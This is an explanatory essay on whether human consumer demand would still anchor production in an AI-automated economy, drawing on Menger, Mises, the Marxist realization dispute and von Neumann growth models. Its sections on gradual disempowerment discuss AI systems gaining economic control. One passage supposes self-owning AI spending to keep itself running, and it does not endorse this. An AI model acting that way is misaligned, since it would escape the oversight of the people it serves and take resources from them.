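# Human final demand as an anchor for production in an AI-run economy

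## Final demand, consumer sovereignty and what the claim says

Human final demand is the money that people, or governments acting for them, spend on goods and services that people use, such as bread, haircuts, rent, school meals and hospital beds. Most production today serves this spending, directly or indirectly, and most people get the money they spend by working. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to do most of the work and make many of the decisions about what to buy and build, wages might stop being the way most people get money.

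A common reply is that firms will always need customers, so production will have to keep serving people. This combines two claims. The necessity claim is that production cannot continue or grow without human consumers. The direction claim is that human spending determines what the economy produces. Either claim can be true without the other, and the explanation starts with the fact that firms mostly buy things in order to sell something else.

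### From a loaf back to the tractor

To make a loaf of bread that somebody buys, the bakery had to buy flour, the mill had to buy grain, and the farm had to buy a tractor. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall called the demand for bread direct because bread satisfies a want directly. He called the demand for the flour mill and the oven indirect because it derives from the demand for bread. Economists now call indirect demand "derived demand".

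Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, numbered goods by their distance from consumption. In *The Causal Connections Between Goods*, an excerpt from his *Principles* published by the Mises Institute, bread is a good of the first order. Flour, salt, fuel and the baker's labour are goods of the second order, grain and grain mills of the third, and fields and farm implements of the fourth. *The Laws Governing Goods-Character*, from the same book, considers what happens to the goods used to make a product when people stop wanting it. If people lost all taste for tobacco, the leaves, the seeds, the cigar makers' skills and the humidors would cease to be goods. The land and general-purpose tools would remain goods because they could serve other wants.

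This is probably one of the sources of the necessity claim, and it looks like a proof of it, but it depends largely on a definition. Menger counts a thing as a good only if it has some causal connection with the satisfaction of a human need. By that definition, a factory that built robots for no human purpose would produce no goods, but that doesn't mean it would stop.

Money moves along the same chain in the other direction. Suppose the farm sells grain for \$1, the mill turns it into flour and sells that for \$2, and the bakery sells the loaf for \$4. Adding up all the sales gives \$7, which counts the grain three times and the flour twice. What the three businesses added is \$1, \$1 and \$2, or \$4 in all, the price of the loaf. That \$4 is also what they have available to pay out as wages, profits, rent, interest and taxes, and to cover wear on their equipment. The people who receive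 it can then buy loaves. Textbooks draw this as the circular flow:

```
households  -- spending on bread, rent, haircuts -->  firms
households  <-- wages, dividends, interest, rent --   firms
```

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, builds its main table the same way. BEA's *Glossary* (2016) describes an account with two sides. One side shows gross domestic product (GDP) as the sum of final expenditures, and the other shows it as the sum of the incomes earned and costs incurred in production.

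The two sides balance no matter who receives the income. If machines took over the farming, milling and baking, the loaf might still sell for \$4 and somebody would still receive the \$4, though very little of it as wages. The circular flow doesn't determine whether the recipient buys bread, a second data centre or nothing.

Menger gave an example of workers losing the wages that fund their demand, though he used it to make a different point. When the American Civil War cut off Europe's cotton in 1862, thousands of mill workers in England and on the continent lost their jobs. Their skills had not changed, and presumably neither had their appetite for bread, but they had to ask for public charity. Economists reserve the term effective demand for spending that buyers are willing and able to make, so an unemployed spinner's hunger is not effective demand until someone gives him money.

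### Why the tractor counts as final

Flour and grain are intermediate goods: a firm uses them up in making something else during the same period. Spending on everything else is final demand, which national accountants split into four parts:

$$Y = C + I + G + NX$$

Here $Y$ is GDP, $C$ is household consumption, $I$ is private investment, $G$ is government purchases (both consumption and investment) and $NX$ is exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because $C$, $I$ and $G$ include spending on foreign goods, which domestic producers did not make.

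The odd member of this list is $I$. Nobody eats a tractor, and the farm wants one only for the grain. Accountants count it as final all the same, because the farm does not use it up within the year. If the tractor lasts fifteen years, treating it like flour would mean that the factory's output vanished from this year's total and turned up in the price of bread over the next fifteen. So they record the whole tractor when the farm buys it, and they record its wear separately, as depreciation. (GDP is "gross" because it leaves the depreciation in. The price of later loaves has to cover that wear, so gross output counts some of the tractor's value a second time. Net domestic product takes it out.)

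"Final" therefore refers to timing, and a good can be final without any person ever using it. BEA (2019) classifies a car that a household buys as consumption, and fixed assets that businesses and governments buy as investment, so the same car bought by a taxi company moves from $C$ to $I$. A loaf that the bakery hasn't sold by the end of the quarter also goes into $I$, as an addition to inventories. *Calculating GDP*, a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, gives Amazon's purchase of robots as a standard case of business investment. A data centre is also investment, while the electricity it uses is an intermediate good, like flour.

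Human final demand is narrower than final demand because it leaves out investment. It covers $C$ and the part of $G$ that pays for things people use. Classifying government purchases takes some judgment, since a school plainly belongs but a missile is arguable.

GDP could in principle rise while $C$ stood still, as long as $I$ rose. The identity is true by construction for any mix of the four parts, so it can't show whether this could happen over the long run. Whether investment can keep growing when consumption doesn't depends on how firms behave.

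### Who gives the orders

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that buyers' choices decide what gets produced. The economist William Harold Hutt named it in the 1930s, but the idea is older. Adam Smith wrote that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production", and in 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter compared the market to a democracy in which every penny carries a vote.

Hutt's own definition is narrower than the one economists later took from him. He wrote in *Economists and the Public* (1936), as quoted in Maxime Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, that the consumer is sovereign when, as a citizen, he has not handed over to political institutions, for authoritarian use, the social power he holds through "his power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". The reviewer for *The Economic Journal* admitted that he could not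 understand the term. Hutt's targets were planners, trade unions and cartels, and he offered consumers' sovereignty as an ideal for judging economic systems, not as a finding that consumers do rule. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, similarly reads Hutt as concerned with who holds power in a free society, with only passing attention to welfare or efficiency.

The ideal of consumer sovereignty was also very flexible. During the Second World War, Hutt accepted central planning as consistent with it, reasoning that consumers most wanted to win the war.

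Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, made the factual claim in a very strong form. In *Human Action*, he compares the economy to a ship, with entrepreneurs at the helm obeying the orders of the captain, who is the consumer. Consumers enforce these orders through profit and loss. A baker who makes bread that nobody wants loses money and eventually his bakery, and someone better at guessing what people want takes his place. Only shops and other sellers of consumer goods deal directly with consumers, but they pass the orders on to their suppliers. To survive, they must buy what suits their customers from whoever sells it at the lowest price, and their suppliers must do the same. Mises concludes that consumers ultimately pay every wage and set the price of every input.

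He allows one exception, monopoly prices. He also grants that the rich cast more votes than the poor, but replies that in a pure market economy they got rich by serving consumers, so the inequality is the result of earlier votes. That reply is clearly weaker if incomes come to depend on who owned the machines when wages fell.

Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, noticed a different weakness. Critics had told Hutt that he neglected what producers want. Hutt answered that a producer who wants something for its own sake is, to that extent, consuming. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, Rothbard accepts this as a definition but points out that it makes consumers' sovereignty hold always, whatever anyone does. An owner who leaves his land idle because he likes looking at it is a consumer, and his wishes rule. For Rothbard, the important question is whether the consumer who rules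 is the one who buys goods in the market or the one who owns the means of making them. The direction claim has the same weakness unless "human spending" means purchases of goods and services that people use. If every wish of every owner qualifies, no possible economy could count against the claim.

### Two claims that come apart

Mises held that consumers decide what the economy makes and that entrepreneurs are its driving force. Mises Wire's *How Consumer Sovereignty and Entrepreneurship Work Together* describes this pairing as seemingly contradictory. The two views are compatible if the first is about where production goes and the second is about what keeps it going. The direction claim and the necessity claim differ in the same way.

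In an isolated company town with one shop, the necessity claim holds but the direction claim fails. If the workers stopped buying, the shop would close, and the factory that supplies it would close soon after. But the company chooses what the shop stocks, and the workers can only buy that or go without, so their spending affects the total amount sold but has very little effect on which goods are sold.

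The opposite case needs more automation. In it, mines, power stations and factories run and repair themselves, and could go on expanding without any human customers. People own all of them in roughly equal shares and spend the proceeds on food, houses and concerts. Firms would compete for that spending as Mises describes, so the direction claim would be true, but the necessity claim would be false because production could continue without that spending.

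The difference matters most if the majority of people lose their incomes. Under the necessity claim, sales collapse, output falls, and the owners of firms acquire a selfish reason to get money back into people's hands, which is why the claim is so reassuring. If only the direction claim is true, output continues but consists of different things. Bakers lose sales, builders of data centres gain them, and business as a whole has no selfish reason to restore people's incomes. People would have influenced what was produced through their spending, so they would lose that influence when they lost their money.

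### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known argument that AI could bring this about is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They call a social system aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want, and they think today's economy is fairly aligned, for a reason that could go away. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest. The buyer can pay because he does useful work too. They note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP and pay for labour around 60%, which they take as a sign that people mostly produce for other people.

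Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence the economy. Explicit influence is deliberate and includes boycotts, strikes, buying from firms whose values one shares, refusing to work in some industries, and giving to causes. Implicit influence is everything else that follows from the economy's reliance on people, chiefly ordinary purchases and work. They think implicit influence matters more and is harder to notice, since nobody has seen an economy without it.

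AI labour would weaken people's influence over production, both as consumers and as workers. Most households pay for what they consume with wages, so a falling labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) cuts their spending unless something replaces the lost income. Strikes lose force when employers can use AI instead, and so does people's refusal to work in an industry they are ashamed of. Firms would also delegate more decisions to AI systems, such as whom to hire, what to invest in and which supplier to use. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms this way, because those that insist on close human oversight would be slower and costlier. They add that a trained system can be copied for the price of the computing, that employers face minimum wages and payroll charges for people but not for AI, and that people will invest less in skills they expect machines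 to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, relative and absolute disempowerment. In a made-up example, an economy grows tenfold while human spending doubles, from 70 units out of 100 to 140 out of 1,000. People are twice as rich, but their share of spending has dropped from 70% to 14%. This is relative disempowerment, in which people may live more comfortably while most economic activity serves something else. Now suppose that data centres compete with farms for land and energy, and food triples in price. If people still spend the same fraction of their money on food, they get two thirds as much as before. If prices rise until people can't afford necessities, even in a booming economy, the result is absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a second route to it, in which markets stop maintaining the supply chains that human survival depends on because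 other customers pay better.

The paper rejects the necessity claim but accepts a conditional form of the direction claim, that human spending directs production as long as humans have most of the money. Its argument is about incentives, and it does not estimate how far or how fast the shift would go. The two percentages describe the present economy and do not show what would happen in a different one. The least precise step is the prediction that AI systems will "command a growing share of economic resources", which might mean that they decide how to spend an owner's money or that they have money of their own. The owners of AI firms are people, and the profits would go to them. The meaning of the prediction therefore depends on whom an AI system is buying for.

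### When the buyer is an AI system

An AI purchasing agent (software that searches, chooses, negotiates or pays on someone's behalf) might order a person's weekly groceries. A person still eats the food, and the spending still counts as household consumption and human final demand. But how closely the choice of food follows the person's wants may change.

An AI system can also buy for a firm. If the bakery's software reorders flour, that is intermediate demand, and if it orders an oven, that is investment. The entry in the accounts is the same whether a manager or the software places the order, even if no employee reviews it. Many such purchases could transform how business works without adding a new kind of demand.

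Or the system might buy on its own account, with money that no person or firm has a claim to, for purposes that are only its own. Kulveit and colleagues raise this possibility in a single sentence, saying that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", and they give no example. Such a system might rent computing simply to keep running. Power stations and chip factories would then be working for it, as mills work for people who eat bread. Only this case would be a new kind of final demand, because the system's spending would be at the end of the chain of derived demand, where a person's spending normally is.

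An AI system's rental of computing might be hard to see in the statistics. The four parts of GDP have no line for a buyer that isn't a household, firm or government, so the rental would probably be recorded as some company's intermediate purchase. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending, which would help, but that measure would also include purchases by a grocery agent whose owner never checks the basket. And if the system wanted computing for its own sake, it would count as a consumer under Hutt's reply to his critics. Consumers' sovereignty would then still hold formally, but with the AI system as the sovereign.

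A borderline case would be a firm whose AI spends all the profit on machines that make more machines, year after year, for an owner who never takes anything out. Legally, these purchases are made for the firm, and the owner could stop them at any time. The national accounts count them as investment, so they add to GDP, even though no consumer good is ever produced. Mises thought this could not last, because a business cannot keep spending money that consumers will not refund through the prices they pay. Other economists have argued for more than a century that it could.

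## The dispute over machines that only make more machines

The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919) made the boldest case that an economy can sell everything it makes while people consume less and less. His history of English business crises came out in Russian in 1894 and in German in 1901, as *Studien zur Theorie und Geschichte der Handelskrisen in England*. In his most extreme case, one worker tends all the machines, and mines produce coal and iron to produce more coal and iron.

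Leading Marxists attacked Tugan-Baranovsky for this, and attacked one another over what was wrong with it. Burlamaqui (2025), in *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*, calls him a forgotten pioneer, although John Maynard Keynes named him "the first and the most original" of the business-cycle theorists he sympathised with. The dispute started from tables that Karl Marx drew up for the second volume of *Capital*.

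### Marx's two departments

Marx divided production into two departments. Department I makes producer goods, such as coal and tractors, and Department II makes consumer goods, such as bread. He split the value of each department's yearly output into three parts: $c$, the producer goods it used up; $v$, the wages it paid; and $s$, the surplus, which goes to the owners.

Suppose first that the owners spend their whole surplus on consumption, so that the economy repeats itself every year. Marx called this simple reproduction. With some made-up numbers:

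| | Producer goods used up ($c$) | Wages ($v$) | Surplus ($s$) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department I (coal, tractors) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Department II (bread) | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

The workers and owners of Department I receive 20 between them. They want bread but have made only coal and tractors. The owners of Department II have bread to sell and need 20 units of producer goods to replace what they used up. The two sides trade, and everything sells because Department II's replacement needs equal Department I's incomes ($c_2 = v_1 + s_1$). If Department I's incomes were 25 instead, 5 units of producer goods would go unsold and bread would fall 5 units short of demand.

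For the economy to grow, owners have to put part of the surplus into extra producer goods and extra workers. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, turned Marx's arithmetic for this case into algebra. Nikolai Bukharin was a Bolshevik leader as well as an economist, and his book is mostly a polemic, but the algebra is useful. He wrote $\alpha$ for the surplus that owners consume, $\beta_c$ for what they spend on additional producer goods, and $\beta_v$ for what they spend on the wages of additional workers. Everything sells if

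$$v_1 + \alpha_1 + \beta_{1v} = c_2 + \beta_{2c}$$

The left side is what the people of Department I, including its new workers, spend on consumer goods, and the right side is what Department II spends on producer goods. Neither side includes $c_1$ or $\beta_{1c}$, the producer goods that Department I uses to replace and enlarge its own stock. Tugan-Baranovsky's whole argument depends on the fact that these quantities can be as large as you like without upsetting the balance with Department II, because mines and steelworks sell these goods to each other.

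### Who buys the surplus?

The realization problem is the question of who buys the part of output that exceeds wages and replacement costs, so that owners receive their profit in money. Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary who taught and wrote on economics, noted in her *Anti-Critique* that economists had argued about it for a century. The Swiss economist Sismondi debated it with Say and Ricardo in the 1820s, and Russian Populists debated it with Russian Marxists in the 1880s and 1890s.

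Her statement of the problem, also in *Anti-Critique*, is probably the clearest. She asks the reader to imagine everything a capitalist society makes in a year stacked in one pile. Some of it replaces machines and materials, and owners buy this from one another. Some of it feeds and houses the workers and the owners. The rest represents the profit owners intend to add to their capital, and somebody has to buy those goods.

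The workers can't buy the surplus output, because they have already spent their wages. If the owners consumed it, they would have nothing to add to their capital. Civil servants, soldiers and clergymen have money only because owners and workers support them, so they bring no new spending power. Selling abroad doesn't help either if the whole world is capitalist, since the same problem exists there.

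Luxemburg considered the remaining answer, that owners buy the surplus from each other in order to expand. She thought this only postponed the problem, because the next year's surplus would be bigger and would need buyers too. She concluded that capitalism depends on customers outside itself, such as peasants, artisans and the populations of colonies, and that it could not grow any further once it had absorbed them all. She used this dependence to explain imperialism.

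Marxists cared about this dispute partly for political reasons. In a passage Bukharin quotes, Luxemburg says that if capital can create a sufficient market for itself, its growth has no objective limit, and Marxism loses its foundation. Tugan-Baranovsky thought capital could create such a market.

### Tugan-Baranovsky's answer

Tugan-Baranovsky thought selling was difficult. In *Periodic Industrial Crises* (1954), a partial translation that spells his name Tuhan-Baranovsky, he describes the travelling agents, consulates, exhibitions and trade museums that exist only to find buyers, and he compares the lack of a market to an elastic band that holds production back. He rejected the usual explanation that workers are too poor to buy what they make.

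He reasoned that spending on producer goods can replace spending on consumer goods. When a machine replaces a worker, demand for the worker's bread falls, but demand for the machine, its fuel and lubricating oil rises. When an owner saves part of his income and invests it, demand for carriages falls and demand for steel rises. If firms have made goods in the right proportions, total demand is no smaller than before. He concluded, in a passage Luxemburg quotes in *The Accumulation of Capital*, that total consumption can fall while total demand for goods grows. He thought crises happen because firms make too much of some goods and too little of others.

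The case of the single worker follows from this. In the version that Bukharin quotes, machines replace every worker except one, who keeps "the entire colossus of machines in motion" and uses it to make consumer goods for the owners and new machines. If the owners then decide to consume less and accumulate more, output shifts further towards producer goods, and each year's coal and iron go into producing more coal and iron until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that readers might find this "utter nonsense".

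He wasn't recommending it. He wrote that an association of producers working for its own needs would never expand production without also expanding consumption. He also admitted that one of his tables, in which total wages fall by 25% a year, was very unlike real capitalist countries. Luxemburg points out that total wages in those countries were growing.

In a small example of the argument, machines do all the work. Production uses up each unit of capital within a year and yields 1.25 units of output, which can be producer goods or consumer goods. The owners start with 800 units of capital.

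| Year | Capital at the start | Output | Owners consume | Owners reinvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |
| 2 | 880 | 1,100 | 60 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 1,040 | 1,300 | | |

Consumption halves between the first year and the second, yet every unit has a buyer in both years, and output grows faster, by 18% instead of 10%. The owners' income, after subtracting the capital used up, is the sum of consumption and net investment (additions to capital). It rises from 200 to 220 because net investment grows from 80 to 160, while consumption falls from 120 to 60.

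The owners also gain, because the most they could consume without shrinking their capital rises from 200 in year 1 to 260 in year 3. The figures in the table hold whether or not they choose to consume it.

### Luxemburg's objection to the arithmetic

Luxemburg complained that Tugan-Baranovsky's proof consisted of Marx's table with different numbers. Such a table can be extended indefinitely. Tugan-Baranovsky took the arithmetic as evidence that real owners behave as the table requires, but he had not shown that they would.

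The example above has the same gap, since it assumes that the owners reinvest 880 in the first year and gives no reason why they would. A machine maker expands because other firms are ordering machines, and they order machines because they expect to sell to firms that are expanding too. Luxemburg summarized this as "the more capital accumulates, the more it accumulates", and she could find no point where this circle started and nothing that drove it.

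This is a good objection, and it limits what the example shows. If the owners consume 60 in year 2 but order only 900 units of producer goods, 140 units go unsold, and firms will probably cut production the year after. So we can't use the example to predict that an economy of machines would grow. Growth depends on what makes owners invest, which tables of this kind don't include.

However, Luxemburg also held that accumulation is impossible in a society of only owners and workers. This example is consistent, which is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. She was right that the output needs buyers again in year 3, when there are 1,300 units to sell. But the owners can again be those buyers, since they receive the income from the 1,300 units and can spend it on one another's products.

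Luxemburg also made a more technical argument. In Marx's second example of a growing economy, owners' consumption rises from 612 in the first year to 820 in the fourth, and the technique of production never changes. Luxemburg changed the technique by assuming that for every unit of new spending on wages, owners put five units into producer goods in the first year, then six, seven and eight in the following years. By the fourth year, the economy was short of 88 units of producer goods and had 88 units of consumer goods that nobody would buy.

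But Luxemburg had changed the technique while keeping the yearly amounts from Marx's table. An economy with 88 units too much bread and 88 too few machines has the wrong proportions, which is what Tugan-Baranovsky said causes crises. She answered that the physical form of the goods fixes the mix in advance, because bread can't become a machine. That's true of bread already in the shops, but over several years owners could build fewer bakeries and more machine works.

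### Bukharin's case against Luxemburg

Bukharin thought the realization problem had a simple solution, which he found by tracing how money circulates. The owners of a mine hire additional workers and pay them \$1, which the workers spend on bread. The bakery's owners use the \$1 to buy additional equipment from the mine's department, so the money returns to the owners there. The additional workers have the additional bread, the bakery has its equipment, and nobody outside the system had to buy anything.

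He thought Luxemburg had missed this because she asked whether the existing workers could buy the surplus out of their existing wages. They couldn't, but growth normally means hiring more people. He also accused her of confusing accumulating capital with hoarding money. Owners who expand their firms end the year with bigger factories, and only some of their wealth is in cash at any one time.

He added that her foreign customers would not solve the problem. If the owners sold their whole surplus abroad for gold, they would be selling the machines and food they need for new factories and workers. To expand, they would have to buy these back from abroad.

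Luxemburg also kept asking for whose sake owners would go on expanding production. Bukharin replied that this is a question about aims, and an economic process can go on without serving anyone's aim. For instance, Marxists believed that the average rate of profit tends to fall, and it would be silly to ask whom the fall is meant to benefit. And if the question is who actually consumes more as the economy grows, Luxemburg had answered it herself when she mentioned that both workers and owners do.

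Bukharin's accounting seems correct. But about half of it relies on newly hired workers, and in Tugan-Baranovsky's extreme case there are none. Without them, only the purchases that owners make from one another remain. Bukharin had insisted, against Luxemburg, that these purchases are valid demand, so he needed a different reason to think they couldn't sustain an economy by themselves.

### Kautsky and the shirt

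Tugan-Baranovsky said that mining and other producer-goods industries were growing faster than consumer-goods industries in all industrial countries, and that manufactured consumer goods made up a shrinking share of Britain's exports. He took this as evidence that human consumption mattered less and less to capitalism.

Karl Kautsky, one of the best-known Marxist theorists in Germany, reviewed the book in 1902, and his review appeared in English in 2019 as *Theories of Crises*. In a passage that Luxemburg quotes, he compares two ways of making clothes. A peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen. Now hundreds of firms may contribute to a single shirt, including those that grow the cotton and those that make the rails, steam engines and wagons that carry it to port. Few of these firms sell anything to the person who wears the shirt, but they all produce for him.

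With international trade, the firms are also in different countries. An old industrial country may specialise in engines and rails while other countries make the shirts. Its statistics then show output of producer goods growing much faster than output of consumer goods, and someone who looks only at that country could easily think the engines have nothing to do with shirts.

Luxemburg disagreed with Kautsky about the facts. She thought that Department I grows faster wherever technology advances, not just in old industrial countries. But she didn't think this showed anything about what production is for, because producing more per hour means that each worker handles more machines and materials under any economic system. She expected the shift to be even faster under socialism, because a capitalist owner buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. If a machine takes six hours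 of labour to build and saves ten hours of work, for which the owner pays wages worth only five hours, the owner won't buy it, though a society that wanted to save labour would.

Together these objections are enough to reject the evidence, because even an economy that exists only to make shirts would build more and more machinery as it became more productive. The objections don't affect the logic of the 800-unit example, which has no foreign trade and covers all production.

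Kautsky's other criticism does apply to the example. He said that Tugan-Baranovsky had built his proof on one exceptional moment, the switch from an economy that repeats itself to one that grows. Similarly, consumption falls in the table because the owners go from consuming 12% of output to consuming about 5.5%. If they then stay at 5.5%, consumption grows along with output, and by year 7 it is higher than it was in year 1. For consumption to keep falling, the owners have to keep cutting the share they consume. This is arithmetically possible, since they could halve their consumption every year and output would still grow by close to 25% a year, but it would be rather strange behavior. It is much easier to imagine the share of output consumed falling permanently than the amount.

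### Where the looms go

Bukharin's main objection was that Tugan-Baranovsky stopped tracing goods before they reached their final buyers. Suppose somebody builds a large machine works. It uses a lot of coal and iron, and the mines use machines, so production looks like a closed circle. But each machine is built for a particular job, and some are built for the textile industry, where fewer workers with better machines produce far more linen than before. Someone eventually has to buy this linen. If nobody does, the textile firms stop ordering machines, the machine works stops ordering iron, and the slump spreads back to the mines.

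He also asked where the additional coal and lubricating oil for the new machines come from. He answered that additional workers produce them, and these workers need bread. That was sensible in 1925, but it fails if machines also do the mining.

Vladimir Lenin had taken much the same position in the 1890s, writing as Vladimir Ilyin. He held that the output of producer goods can and must grow faster than that of consumer goods, but not in complete independence of it. Bukharin quotes him as writing that "a definite condition of consumption is one of the elements of proportionality". This put Lenin between the two sides. He disagreed with the Populists that capitalism always produces a surplus it can't sell, but he thought crises were inevitable because unplanned production keeps getting the proportions wrong, which can include the proportion of consumer goods.

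Suppose that in year 2 of the example, firms expect the owners to consume 120 again. They make 120 units of consumer goods and 980 of producer goods, but the owners want 60 and 1,040. So 60 units of consumer goods go unsold, and producer goods are 60 units short. The fall in consumption does no harm only if firms foresee it and change what they make in time.

Tugan-Baranovsky claimed that no fall in consumption can cause a general surplus so long as industries produce in the right proportions. Bukharin pointed out that producing more consumer goods than people will buy is itself a wrong proportion. The claim is then true but not very informative, because it means only that everything sells if firms have correctly foreseen what everyone will buy.

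This gives consumption a role again, but a smaller one than in the necessity claim. In Bukharin's own example, a single trust of capitalists runs the economy according to a plan, and the workers are kept poor. He thought that this economy could grow, though not especially fast, and that it would have no crises. The planners would store any surplus machines, and they would hand out any surplus food for the workers like fodder or destroy it. Bukharin evidently believed that production needs a match between what firms make and what somebody will take, rather than prosperous workers. A plan can supply that match without giving the workers anything extra.

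### Impossible or pointless

Bukharin argued that if the coal and iron are eventually used to make machines, railways and textile mills, consumer demand matters in the way just described. If they serve only to produce more coal and iron, he said, the single worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling, because it would make no economic difference if neither he nor his products existed.

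This is hard to dispute as a judgement about human welfare, because nobody eats, wears or lives in anything the loop produces. But it is not a reason to expect the loop to stop, since the machines would run just as well without meeting any human need.

Bukharin even conceded that a closed loop could not suffer from general overproduction. If an economy makes only coal and iron, and uses each to produce the other, then having too much iron simply means having too little coal. He compared this to a swing, whose two ends can't both go up at once. This holds only if owners spend what they receive, since coal and iron could both go unsold if owners held on to the money. Otherwise, general overproduction requires a final product, such as linen, that no producer uses as an input. An economy that makes nothing for consumers has no such product, so a shortage of consumers is a danger only to an economy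 that still produces for them.

Bukharin's remaining argument was that Tugan-Baranovsky's theory of production conflicts with the Austrian theory of value, which Tugan-Baranovsky had also accepted. Under the Austrian theory, coal gets its value from the consumer goods it helps to make, so coal that never contributes to anything a person uses should be worthless. Bukharin was right that the two theories conflict, but his argument relies again on Menger's definition of a good, and it doesn't settle what would happen. An owner who wants iron to expand his coal mine will give up coal to get it, even if the coal is worthless under the Austrian theory.

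The critics showed that firms can't go on expanding textile mills if nobody will ever take the cloth, and that an economy can't sell everything if it makes the wrong mix of goods. They also showed that owners who don't want to invest won't do so just because a table shows that they could. These limits are real, but none of them rules out machines that need only coal, iron and each other. Bukharin thought such extreme automation was inconceivable in real life, so he had little reason to look for a limit that would rule it out. An assumption close to the one he dismissed is now worth considering, because AI may come to do most of the work.

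Bukharin also could not easily object that making machines only to make more machines is pointless, because he rejected a similar objection from Luxemburg. She said that only fanatics would expand production for the sake of expanding it. He replied with a passage from Marx, which compares the industrial capitalist to a miser who wants to accumulate wealth for its own sake, except that the capitalist builds up real production instead of a hoard of gold. On this view, an economy can be pointless for nearly everybody and still be what its owners want.

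## Growth models that need no consumers

In the winter of 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann read a paper at a Princeton seminar about an economy in which people consume only what they need in order to work. It came out in German in 1938 and in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). Tugan-Baranovsky had argued from tables whose numbers he picked himself, but von Neumann proved that for any set of production methods, some mix of goods can expand at a steady rate (or shrink at one, if the methods are poor), and that at some set of prices this expansion covers its costs.

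### Goods made from other goods

Von Neumann described production as a list of processes. Running process $i$ once uses up an amount $a_{ij}$ of each good $j$ and produces an amount $b_{ij}$ of it one period later. The $a_{ij}$ form the input matrix and the $b_{ij}$ form the output matrix. A new machine goes into a process and comes out as a different good, a one-year-old machine, so the model needs no extra rules for wear. The activity level $x_i$ is how many times process $i$ runs.

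He looked for balanced growth, in which every activity level rises by the same factor $\alpha$ each period. Next period's inputs have to come out of this period's output, so for every good $j$

$$\alpha \sum_i a_{ij}x_i \le \sum_i b_{ij}x_i$$

If there is more of a good than the processes can use, its price is zero.

The other condition concerns prices, $y_j$, and the interest factor $\beta$, which is 1 plus the interest rate. In equilibrium, no process can earn more than interest on the cost of its inputs, so for every process $i$

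$$\beta \sum_j a_{ij}y_j \ge \sum_j b_{ij}y_j$$

A process that earns less than this makes a loss, and nobody runs it.

Together these conditions make $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal. Goods in excess have no value, and loss-making processes don't run, so neither affects the totals. The value of all output is then $\alpha$ times the value of all inputs by the first condition, and $\beta$ times the same amount by the second. Intuitively, owners who reinvest all their interest get richer at the rate of interest. Von Neumann also showed that $\alpha$ is the largest growth factor the technology allows, so a planner who ignored prices could not make the economy grow faster.

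### Iron and coal

The smallest interesting case has two goods:

| To make one unit of | Iron used up | Coal used up |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Coal | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Making one unit of iron and one unit of coal uses up 0.5 units of each. So 100 units of each can become 200, then 400, and the growth factor is 2.

Other mixes grow more slowly. Making two units of iron and one of coal uses up 0.7 units of iron and 0.9 of coal. The coal stock can then grow by only 11% per period, and iron can't grow faster than coal for long because making iron takes coal.

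The prices that go with this growth are \$4 for iron and \$3 for coal. A unit of iron takes \$2 of inputs and a unit of coal takes \$1.50, so both industries double their money each period. The interest factor is 2, the same as the growth factor.

Now let people take a share $c$ of each good for themselves, say coal to heat their homes and iron for cooking pots. Only the remaining $1-c$ goes back into production, so the growth factor is $2(1-c)$.

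| Share people consume ($c$) | Growth factor | Output of each good after 10 periods, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 102,400 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | about 35,700 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | about 5,770 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |

If people consume more than half, the economy shrinks. It grows fastest when they consume nothing, because here consumption only takes inputs away from production.

The necessity claim is therefore false in this economy as a claim about what is physically possible. The people would presumably still prefer to consume something. If they take 10% instead of 50%, they start with 10 units of each good instead of 50, but after three periods their 10% share is already 58 units.

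### When machines replace the workers

Von Neumann counted workers' necessities among the inputs of the processes they work in, like fuel for a furnace. Bread gets baked in his model because miners can't work without it. He assumed that the supply of labour could expand without limit and that all income above workers' necessities is reinvested.

In the iron-and-coal economy, workers might need 20% of output to live on, which would give a growth factor of 1.6. If machines could do the same work and needed only 5% of output for upkeep, replacing the workers would cut their consumption to zero and raise the growth factor to 1.9.

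The bakeries would close too. Once no process used bread, any bread would be surplus and its price would be zero. A bakery would pay for flour and earn nothing, so nobody would run it, and mills that could sell flour only to bakeries would close next. The iron that used to go into ovens would go into mining machines instead. Unlike the smokers in Menger's tobacco example, people here would still want the product, but they couldn't pay for it.

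*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, does this calculation with official tables of what 398 sectors of the US economy buy from one another, assuming that robots or AI systems do every worker's job. Consumer goods drop out because manufacturers don't use them as inputs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that some production costs would also disappear, since a mining company without staff needs no lunches, managers' offices or driver's cabs. One version, which allows for construction delays and assumes that plants run at emergency intensity, gives a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which doubles output in about a year.

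AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gets a similar doubling time from the same kind of tables. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year. A von Neumann growth rate is an upper limit because it assumes that all output is reinvested.

### Whether a system can reproduce itself

A machine economy can't grow if making a tonne of steel takes more than a tonne of steel, counting the steel used to mine the coal. David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published the general condition for avoiding this in 1949. As Nikaido (2018) explains in *Hawkins–Simon Conditions*, the condition applies to economies in which each industry makes one good from fixed proportions of inputs.

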